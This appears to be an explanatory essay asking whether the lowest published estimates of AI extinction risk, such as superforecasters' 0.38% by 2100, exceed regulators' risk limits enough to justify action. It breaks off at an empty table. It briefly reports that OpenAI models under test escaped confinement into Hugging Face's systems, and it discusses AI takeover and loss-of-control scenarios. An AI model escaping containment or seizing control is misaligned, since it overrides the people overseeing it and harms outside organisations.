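# Whether even skeptics' low estimates of AI catastrophe are high enough to justify action

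## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

AI researchers, company staff and professional forecasters have published estimates of the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, ranging from less than 1% to near certainty. Some people argue that even the lowest serious estimates justify acting before the experts agree, because those estimates exceed the risks that regulators accept from other technologies. For example, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. (Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with a proven record on questions that resolve within months or a few years.) Some critics reply that the disagreement still matters because the size of the probability determines which measures are justified. Others think the estimates are too unreliable to compare with anything.

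### How the question became public

These numbers reached a wide public in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, replied with an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) dates the reply to Tuesday, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, filed from London, dates it to Wednesday, probably because of the time difference. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models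 was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans, arising from systems that improve themselves.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed him, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called Coxon's timing exaggerated but his account of the two companies plausible, in a passage reprinted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

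Much of the dispute then shifted from the danger itself to its estimated probability. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said that regulation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Both spoke to CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried. The economist Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of 23 September, wondered whether trading such estimates was a way to start the serious conversation or to avoid it. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, who had called 10% "not unreasonable" while also saying that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

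In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a reissue of their 2024 essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject all such figures as a basis for policy. They grant that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society, but they question how anyone could know that the chance is that high. So if Hubinger is right, there is little left to argue about whether to act. Whether to act is harder to decide if the most sceptical forecasters are right.

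### The argument in four steps

The claim that low estimates suffice can be set out as follows.

1. The lowest serious estimate of the probability of AI extinction is at least *x*.
2. Regulators act on risks of size *t*.
3. *x* is greater than *t*.
4. So society should act, whoever is right about the probability.

A reader's comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* comes close to the conclusion. The reader wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case the aim would be to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude. The argument above applies to even lower estimates. In that argument, a low estimate is a published probability of about 0.4% or less, a fifth of the reader's 2%, that AI will cause extinction or existential catastrophe this century.

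Step 1 depends on what the low figures mean. If a forecaster who answers 0.4% has weighed the matter and would bet differently at 0.04%, then *x* is 0.4%. If the answer only means "very unlikely", there is no *x* to put into the argument. A second commenter on Hanania's article argued that some optimistic forecasters have surely allowed for the possibility that governments will ban or curb the technology. Their low figures would then partly depend on governments acting. The probability without action would be higher, which helps step 1, and it would be circular to cite the low figure as a reason for doing nothing.

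Step 2 depends on what regulators do when a risk passes one of their limits, and on whether their reasons for choosing that limit for a reactor or an airliner also apply to AI. Step 3 requires *x* and *t* to measure the same thing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a level of risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A limit on the chance that one neighbour of a plant dies in a given year and an estimate of the chance that everyone dies by 2100 differ in both severity and period, so their percentages alone don't show which risk is greater.

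The argument depends most on step 4, which is also its least supported step. Step 4 requires a further premise, that some measure is worth taking if the risk of catastrophe is 0.4% and would also satisfy someone who believes the risk is 20%. The first three steps could all be true even if no such measure existed, or if people with low and high estimates did not both support one, so both points need separate evidence.

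### What "doom" covers

People in the field call a person's estimate *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". The phrase may go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to a New York Times article cited in L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*. The term usually means the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, but many people use it to mean only the probability that AI will kill humanity, and the difference between the two probabilities can be large.

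*Extinction* is the narrowest outcome. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of it for years, told CNN that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". The organisers of the 2022 tournament needed a definition that a judge could check, so they counted any AI-caused fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

In the same tournament, *catastrophe* meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. That would be the worst event in recorded history, though most people could survive it. The Irish Times reported that the forecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of the century gave a 2.1% chance of catastrophe, more than five times as high. The catastrophe estimate is higher because it covers nearly every way extinction could happen, as well as many events that stop short of extinction.

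*Existential catastrophe* is broader than extinction in another way, because it also includes the lasting collapse or disempowerment of humanity, such as futures in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. Suppose someone sees a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that AI systems take permanent control while people survive. This person would answer 1% if asked about extinction and 10% if asked for a p(doom), and a newspaper could print either as "the chance that AI destroys us". Existential catastrophe and the tournament's catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other, since a permanent loss of control need not kill a tenth of humanity and humanity could recover from losing a tenth.

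The September warnings mixed these outcomes. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as TheWrap reported. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) refers to extinction in its headline, but quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Surveys also mix outcomes. In the one that Hanania dates to December 2024, researchers' answers were 1% at the lower quartile, 10% at the median and 25% at the upper quartile. That median isn't comparable with the 0.38% figure, because the survey asked about extinction or extreme disempowerment.

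### Dates and rates

A probability also needs a date. The *cumulative probability* of an event is the chance that it happens at any time before a given date, so it never falls as the date moves later. Harford gives an example in which only the date changes, taken from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

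Regulators mostly work per year, so the comparison in step 3 needs an *annual rate*: the chance per year that would add up to a given cumulative probability if it were constant. If *P* is the cumulative probability over *n* years and *r* the annual rate, then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, and so *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For small probabilities, this is very close to dividing *P* by *n*. Taking Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10% within ten years gives an annual rate of about 1.05%.

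Some news reports changed Hubinger's ten-year period. The Irish Times reported a 10% chance of extinction by the next football World Cup, in the summer of 2030. That works out to about 2.8% a year, more than two and a half times the annual risk Hubinger's claim implies. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", though the article itself gives the correct period. L'Express kept the ten years but attributed the figure to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

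The annual rate is an average and may not match the risk in any actual year. Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk and fears systems that do not yet exist, so his view implies that the risk is well under 1% this year and much higher than 1% in some later year. A constant rate describes the risk from a nuclear plant in steady operation far better.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

When people say that a risk is "above the threshold for action", they may have any of three rules in mind.

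The strictest rule sets an *upper limit*, the level of risk above which a regulator will not normally allow an activity. A second rule sets a *lower limit*, above which the operator must reduce the risk and below which the regulator asks for no further reduction. In the *tolerable region* between the two limits, the regulator allows the risk only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation sets the upper limit for the death of a member of the public at one in ten thousand per plant-year and the lower limit at one in a million, a hundred times lower.

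The third rule is a trigger for monitoring or planning. Crossing it prompts closer scrutiny, but forbids nothing and may not even require a reduction. Koessler and colleagues want limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, to work this way, as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 operations, though it also imposes stricter duties on models above it. The rule does not specify a probability of harm.

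AI companies have mostly defined their own limits by capability, meaning what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitment let them define these thresholds by capabilities instead of by estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues supported using capabilities for the time being because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

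The meaning of "act" in step 2 depends on which kind of limit *t* is. Passing an upper limit is a reason to stop the activity, while passing a lower limit is a reason to continue it but make it safer at a reasonable cost. An advocate who chooses the lowest available *t* to make step 3 easy to establish therefore cannot read step 4 as a call to stop.

### What "act" can mean

The measures now under discussion differ greatly in how large a burden they impose and on whom. *Research and monitoring* let developers continue their work while governments test models and study how they fail. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to CBS News. *Disclosure and audits* require developers to publish what they know and let outsiders check it. The Los Angeles Times reported that, in the week of Coxon's resignation, Governor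 Gavin Newsom of California signed one bill setting up a framework for independent bodies to verify AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors.

*Licensing* goes further by barring a developer from training or releasing a model above some threshold until a regulator agrees. *Slowing development* holds back even developers who have broken no rule. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon hoped for pacing agreements between American companies and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter on the subject. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a call for a coordinated global slowdown, but the sentence that CBS News quotes is a narrower request for the US government to support an international effort to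 develop the tools for pacing AI development. A person could sign that and still oppose using the tools this year.

*Prohibition*, the last of the measures, can be conditional. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would forbid developing superintelligence until a federal regulator has established safety rules. Once those rules existed, the ban could become something close to a licensing scheme.

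The further a measure goes, the more justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the open release of AI models. A government that did this would be asking particular people and companies to give up a benefit because of a speculative risk, and would owe them an explanation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, sees a far larger downside to slowing down. He said on the day Coxon resigned that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

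Some measures avoid this difficulty because they address harms that have already occurred. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their confinement and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and suggested better security practice as the more attainable place to start, a suggestion that doesn't depend on any p(doom).

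## The lowest published estimates

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons and disease were to kill a large part or all of humanity. The following spring, the institute brought back eleven of the sceptics to argue with people who were far more worried. The sceptics' median ended up lower, at 0.12%, though for a differently defined outcome.

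### The 2022 tournament

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts included AI researchers from leading companies and universities, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. Only 29 of them answered the question on AI extinction as specialists in AI. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. The experts' figures therefore don't represent AI researchers at large, and the organisers did not claim that they did.

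The tournament's organisers could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect the prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that they instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The participants worked through four stages, discussing their forecasts in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would lead both groups to the same good estimates.

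Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One of them, commenting on the institute's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another had wanted to set up calls because they had never seen people change their minds about anything so complicated in a comment thread. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The lack of agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a deep disagreement than it first appears.

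The median answers were as follows.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The two groups disagreed most about the near future. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. The superforecasters also placed nearly all of the danger late in the century. Subtracting their 2050 median from their 2100 median leaves more than nine tenths of the total, though this is only a rough guide because the difference between two medians need not be the median of the differences. They expected advanced AI to arrive slowly, with a median chance of about 20% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have declared by 2050 that artificial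 general intelligence existed. Someone who accepts their view of what such systems would do, but expects the systems decades earlier, can't simply adopt their 0.38% estimate.

The superforecasters still rated AI as more likely to cause human extinction by 2100 than the other dangers they considered. Their median estimates were 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. For 2030, however, they rated nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to end humanity.

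The ranking helps the case for action only if the forecasters' extinction estimates are generally sound, and there is some reason to doubt that. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, so the answers partly reflect how dangerous a person thinks the world is. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war more than a million times lower than the typical answer in the tournament. If Grilo is right, the same general sense of danger may have inflated the figures for AI.

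### What the median hides

Half of the superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less. Grilo went through the individual answers and found that seven of the 163 respondents, including six superforecasters, gave exactly zero.

Taken literally, zero is a strange answer because no evidence could raise it, whereas news that AI systems had seized a missile base could raise an estimate of one in a billion. Grilo calls predictions of zero unreasonable and left them out of his averages. He supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low", which is probably right.

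The answers above zero also differ enormously. Grilo gives them as annual rates. Over the 78 years to the end of 2100, the lowest comes to about one in 100 billion and the highest to about 92%, a gap of about eleven orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers alone spanned nearly as much. Extreme answers can be flukes or typing errors, so it makes sense to trim the ends. Among all participants who gave nonzero answers, the 5th percentile is about one in a million, the median about 1% and the 95th percentile about 37%. The 95th percentile is still almost 400,000 times the 5th.

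Ordinary reasoning can produce differences of this size. Claire, one of the sceptics in the 2023 project (the institute gave everyone an alias), wrote that there were "many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction", many of them improbable. Suppose there are six such steps, each of which can happen only if the previous one has. A forecaster who gives each step a one-in-ten chance arrives at a final estimate of one in a million. Another, who gives each step a one-in-two chance, arrives at about 1.6%. They differ by a factor of only five on any single step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 15,000. Claire's own figure was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion.

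The median does not show how low the lower half of the superforecasters' estimates goes. If every superforecaster below 0.38% had answered zero instead, the median would still have been about 0.38%. This same property makes the median a robust summary when a few answers are extreme.

Other ways of averaging the same answers give quite different results. Grilo's arithmetic mean for all participants, again without the zeros, is about 22 times his geometric mean. The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so a single zero would make it zero. Converted to the whole period up to 2100, the arithmetic mean is about 9% and the geometric mean about 0.4%. The forecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI could therefore be 9%, 1% or 0.4%, depending on how one combines their answers.

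One commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that the confidence intervals around the group medians for total extinction risk were surprisingly narrow, with the top of the superforecasters' interval only about twice the bottom. Another replied that the intervals describe what the median person in the group would forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. A second tournament with similar people might well produce nearly the same median, even if that median were far from the truth.

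### The sceptics who returned in 2023

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that participants failed to agree because many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation with a much more intensive exercise in April and May 2023.

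The researchers recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) from the tournament participants who had given extinction caused by AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance. They looked for people who had written good rationales and worked well with others. The opposing group was eleven "concerned" participants, made up of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the researchers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

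The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century's AI may matter so much, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

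The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning at least a million years with either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. This is much narrower than the term's usual meaning. It excludes a future in which AI systems rule over a large and fairly prosperous human population. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after deciding that some of the danger lay in a kind of AI takeover that the definition left out.

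| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks of effort, even the most worried sceptic gave a slightly lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. The participants could summarise each other's arguments accurately and still disagreed, which counts against Alexander's explanation. The small rise in the sceptics' median doesn't show that they were gradually being persuaded, because five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while another raised a figure only to correct a typing error.

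The 0.12% does not support the first low estimate, although it is sometimes cited that way. The organisers picked the sceptics because they had given answers below 1% in 2022, so the group's median was bound to be low the next year unless some members changed their minds. This selection also explains why the median is lower than 0.38% even though the outcome in 2023 was slightly wider than extinction. The project does show that people can study the case for alarm for 80 hours and still hold a low estimate.

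The choice of average matters here too, because the sceptics' mean was almost four times their median. A single answer of 2% accounts for about two fifths of that mean.

### What the sceptics feared

The sceptics gave much higher probabilities for outcomes short of extinction. When asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic gave 1%, about ten times the group's figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned participants' median was 32%.

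Blake, a sceptic who put existential catastrophe at 0.2%, gave 1.5% for this question. Under the rules, a disaster counted as caused by AI if it would not have occurred without AI developments after 2022. Blake expected AI to be part of almost everything by then, and so struggled to think of any disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid strike, in which AI had no major role. A war that began because AI had upset the balance of power would probably count. So some of the 1.5% is the risk of war or of an engineered virus in a world full of AI, and measures aimed at runaway systems might not reduce that risk. Blake nevertheless called it a "low but still exceptionally worrisome chance".

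The two groups disagreed most about the chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 0.02% and the concerned participants at 12%, which is 600 times higher. For extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI, the estimates were 0.03% and 0.5%, a factor of about 17. For extinction caused unintentionally by an AI, they were 0.01% and 3%.

They came closest when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The list included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. Over the next thousand years the median sceptic thought there was a 30% chance of at least one of these, and the median concerned participant 40%. For the years before 2100 the figures were 7.6% and 35%. For the following century the order reversed, with the sceptics at 12% and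 the concerned at 3%. (The sceptics' medians for the separate periods add up to more than 30%, because medians need not add up.)

The sceptics' estimates seem to be low more because they expect change to take a long time than because they are confident in AI. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's. But they expected the last few tasks, robotics and adoption to take far longer. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045, although three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics' estimates are therefore low partly because the question covers only this century. That gives them a reason to prepare, but also a reason to think there is time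 to do so.

Both groups' 2023 estimates seem to assume some future regulation. One sceptic, James, said that "AI experts understate the likely extent of guardrails". The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason, compared with 4% among the concerned group. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers had begun to take the subject seriously. The organisers did not ask for estimates that assumed no regulation, so it is unclear how much higher the sceptics' figure would be without it.

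### "Too damn high"

Rosenberg and colleagues write that many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote Gus, who at one point put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.5%. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when describing the other camp, because the sceptics were concerned too. Another sceptic called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

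One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

This is better evidence than an advocate's assurance that sceptics ought to be worried, because it comes from sceptics, but it is not enough to support the argument. The remark about policy concerns a 1% risk, roughly the group's median for the deaths of 60% of humanity, rather than the 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Gus's remark also goes no lower than 1%. Neither remark shows what the sceptic who made it would say about a risk of one in a million, the lowest estimate in the group at the end. The word "many" is based on a handful of quotations from a group of eleven people. The organisers had chosen them partly for being collaborative, and they had just spent two months with the other side. Critics who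 think the whole debate is a distraction would probably feel differently. None of the people quoted names a measure they would support.

### Sceptics outside the tournament

Some well-known critics give figures far below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or decline to give any. When pressed for a number in 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom take AI risk very seriously, were incredulous. But at least a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an even lower probability for extinction by 2100, thirty years after Thorstad's date.

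Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has refused to name an exact probability but considers extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and their estimates would put his probability below about one in a million this century. The tournament's participants ranked the two risks in the opposite order. In Grilo's figures, the median for AI is about 200 times the median for natural causes of extinction other than disease, a category that includes asteroids, comets and volcanoes.

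Gary Marcus has called extinction "pretty unlikely", which could mean 5% or one in a billion, and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of Covid "fairly high". Someone who holds both views may want strict regulation whatever the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such figures and give none of their own.

The lowest published estimates may be well above the lowest that informed people hold. People who think the danger is negligible have less reason to work out a probability for it, and some object on principle to doing so. Published figures therefore probably overrepresent people who find the question worth answering.

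The superforecasters' figures are also old, last updated on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The sceptics of 2023 gave their answers when GPT-4 was new. More recent figures mostly measure something else. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook gives "under 5%" by 2050 for the deaths of roughly a billion people, about an eighth of humanity. That outcome is similar to the tournament's definition of catastrophe, but "under 5%" could be above or below the superforecasters' 2.13% for 2100. In the researcher survey of December 2024, even the lower quartile of 1% was above the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, though some of the difference may be because the survey also included extreme disempowerment.

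### Which estimates count as serious

Anyone who says that even the lowest serious estimates justify action needs a reason to set aside Thorstad, LeCun and the superforecasters who answered zero. Selecting forecasters by their records, which give the 0.38% its authority, would remove almost none of the low answers, because superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros. They also earned those records on questions about the next year or two. Records also don't clearly favour either camp on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A commenter on the 2022 results pointed out that some other forecasters with strong records, including the group Samotsvety and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus, give higher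 risks from AI than the typical superforecaster.

One finding does support the low estimates. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from every source. The organisers are testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-term forecasting, but they do not yet know. The skill may show only that someone understands other forecasters well.

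Requiring effort works no better than requiring a record. Even after about 80 hours, the sceptics' final answers ranged from one in a million to one in fifty. Requiring stated reasons wouldn't exclude the lowest figures either, as Claire's chain of steps shows. A ban on zeros is easy to defend, but anyone could get round it by answering one in a trillion, which is still far below any limit a regulator might use.

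Advocates can defend the claim that the median estimate among people with good forecasting records is around 0.1% to 0.4%, depending on who takes part. That is a reasonable value for *x* in the argument's first step, but it is not the lowest estimate, so using it weakens the conclusion. The original claim was that society should act whoever is right about the probability. With a group median, the claim becomes that society should act if the typical sceptic is right, and someone who puts the probability at one in a million can consistently reject that.

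Another way to deal with the very low estimates is to average them with higher ones. Suppose a government gives 90% credence to the view that the chance of extinction is one in a million, and 10% to the AI experts' median of 3%. Its own probability should then be 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.3%. Replacing one in a million with zero would hardly change the result. If a government is unsure whom to believe, the result depends much less on how low the sceptics' estimate is than on how much credence the government gives the higher one. But this reasoning won't persuade anyone who gives the higher estimate no credence, and it relies on the experts' 3%, one of the numbers that the appeal to low estimates was supposed to make unnecessary.

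## The case that even the lowest estimates call for action

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that AI companies are running a far greater risk than people accept from nuclear power. Like most advocates of action, he usually starts from estimates of 10% or more. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% exceeds some of the limits that regulators set for other hazards, but not all. Some measures may also be cheap enough to justify whether or not the risk exceeds a regulator's limit.

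### How small a chance of extinction would be acceptable

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), an interview reposted on a blog, quotes Russell on how much risk people should accept. If they accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, he says, the highest chance of extinction they should accept is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Extinction is worse than a meltdown, so its limit should be stricter. Russell's factor of 10 to 100 is modest, because extinction would kill about a million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 8,000.

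Russell reached a similar figure by different reasoning in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He thought the human race would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

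Russell started from a figure of one in ten million. He told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below that level, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses one in ten million a year as its lower limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Its upper limit is one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. So Russell's figure is closer to the level at which British inspectors stop asking for improvements than to the level at which they would stop a plant. If he had started from the upper limit and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, he would have arrived at one in a million to one in ten million a year for extinction. The superforecasters' estimate is still at least 49 times higher than anything in that range.

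Some of Russell's multipliers are less sound. In New Delhi he said that engineers at the leading companies now put the risk at 60% or 70%, "so we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Ten million times a risk of one in ten million is already a certainty, so 50 million times that risk is impossible. The multiplier fits his own limit of one in 100 million only if the resulting probabilities of 10% to 50% apply to a single year, but the estimates he cites cover years or decades. He was more careful in Whitworth's interview, where he called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Measured against one in 100 million, that implies an annual risk of 0.1% to 1%, roughly equivalent to a 10% risk spread over a few decades.

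Low estimates also exceed Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, by smaller but still large factors. The superforecasters' median is about 4,900 times the limit, and the median of the 2023 sceptics is about 1,600 times the limit. The least worried of those sceptics at the end of the project gave one in a million by 2100, which is still slightly over it. Claire's earlier answer of one in a billion was well under. Anyone who accepts Russell's limit can therefore apply the argument to almost everyone in that group, but the limit is his own judgement of what people would tolerate, and a critic can choose a less strict one.

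Russell doesn't claim to know the probability. When the lawyers asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. His main argument is that developers should have to prove their systems are safe. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he describes a barrier that developers may cross only after demonstrating that their system has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. In an earlier interview with NDTV, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Under such a rule, a developer would still have to show that its own system was safe, even if an outsider put the risk at 0.38%. People who expect very different levels of danger could support the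 rule, provided they thought it worth the delay.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, relies less on comparisons with other industries. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that catastrophic events such as extinction, or the destruction of democracies, are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". But 1% is more than two and a half times the superforecasters' figure, so the remark doesn't cover every serious estimate, though people often cite it as if it did. If Bengio meant 1% by 2100, the risk would also be just above the British upper limit for a member of the public, so a regulator would normally agree that it is unacceptable.

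Bengio's written argument also applies to lower estimates. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he accepts that experts may disagree about the probabilities, but thinks extinction would be so catastrophic that it needs special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Few people would call 0.38%, or about one in 260, infinitesimal. However, special attention could mean no more than research and monitoring, so this version covers lower estimates by justifying less action.

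Press articles that make this comparison usually use much higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and gave the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Almost any regulator would act on a one-in-ten risk, so the example does little to show whether the low estimates also justify action.

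### From a forecast for the century to a chance per year

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the 78 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, which averages about 4.9 in 100,000 per year. The 2023 sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% covers 77 years and a slightly broader outcome, and averages about 1.6 in 100,000 per year.

These rates can be compared with limits on one person's risk of death because extinction would kill practically everyone. If the chance of extinction in a given year is 4.9 in 100,000, each person has about that chance of dying that way that year. The comparison ignores that everyone would die together, so it leaves out much of what makes extinction worse than other deaths.

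British regulators publish limits on the risk of death that suit the comparison. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets the upper limit at a one in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same upper limit for the public, with a lower limit of one in a million.

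The American aviation limit is harder to convert because it is set per flight hour, and an AI system has no flight hours. Koessler and colleagues give it as one in a billion per hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on safely and landing. Russell told Whitworth that developing human-level AI is like putting the whole world on a plane that takes off and never lands. That plane would fly 8,766 hours a year, so the limit would allow a crash risk of about 0.88 in 100,000 a year. This conversion is rough, and someone who thought of AI as a fleet of aircraft would allow a higher total.

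The table puts the estimates and limits in order, from the highest annual rate to the lowest.

| Estimate or limit | Chance per year, in 100,000 | Cumulative probability by 2100 |
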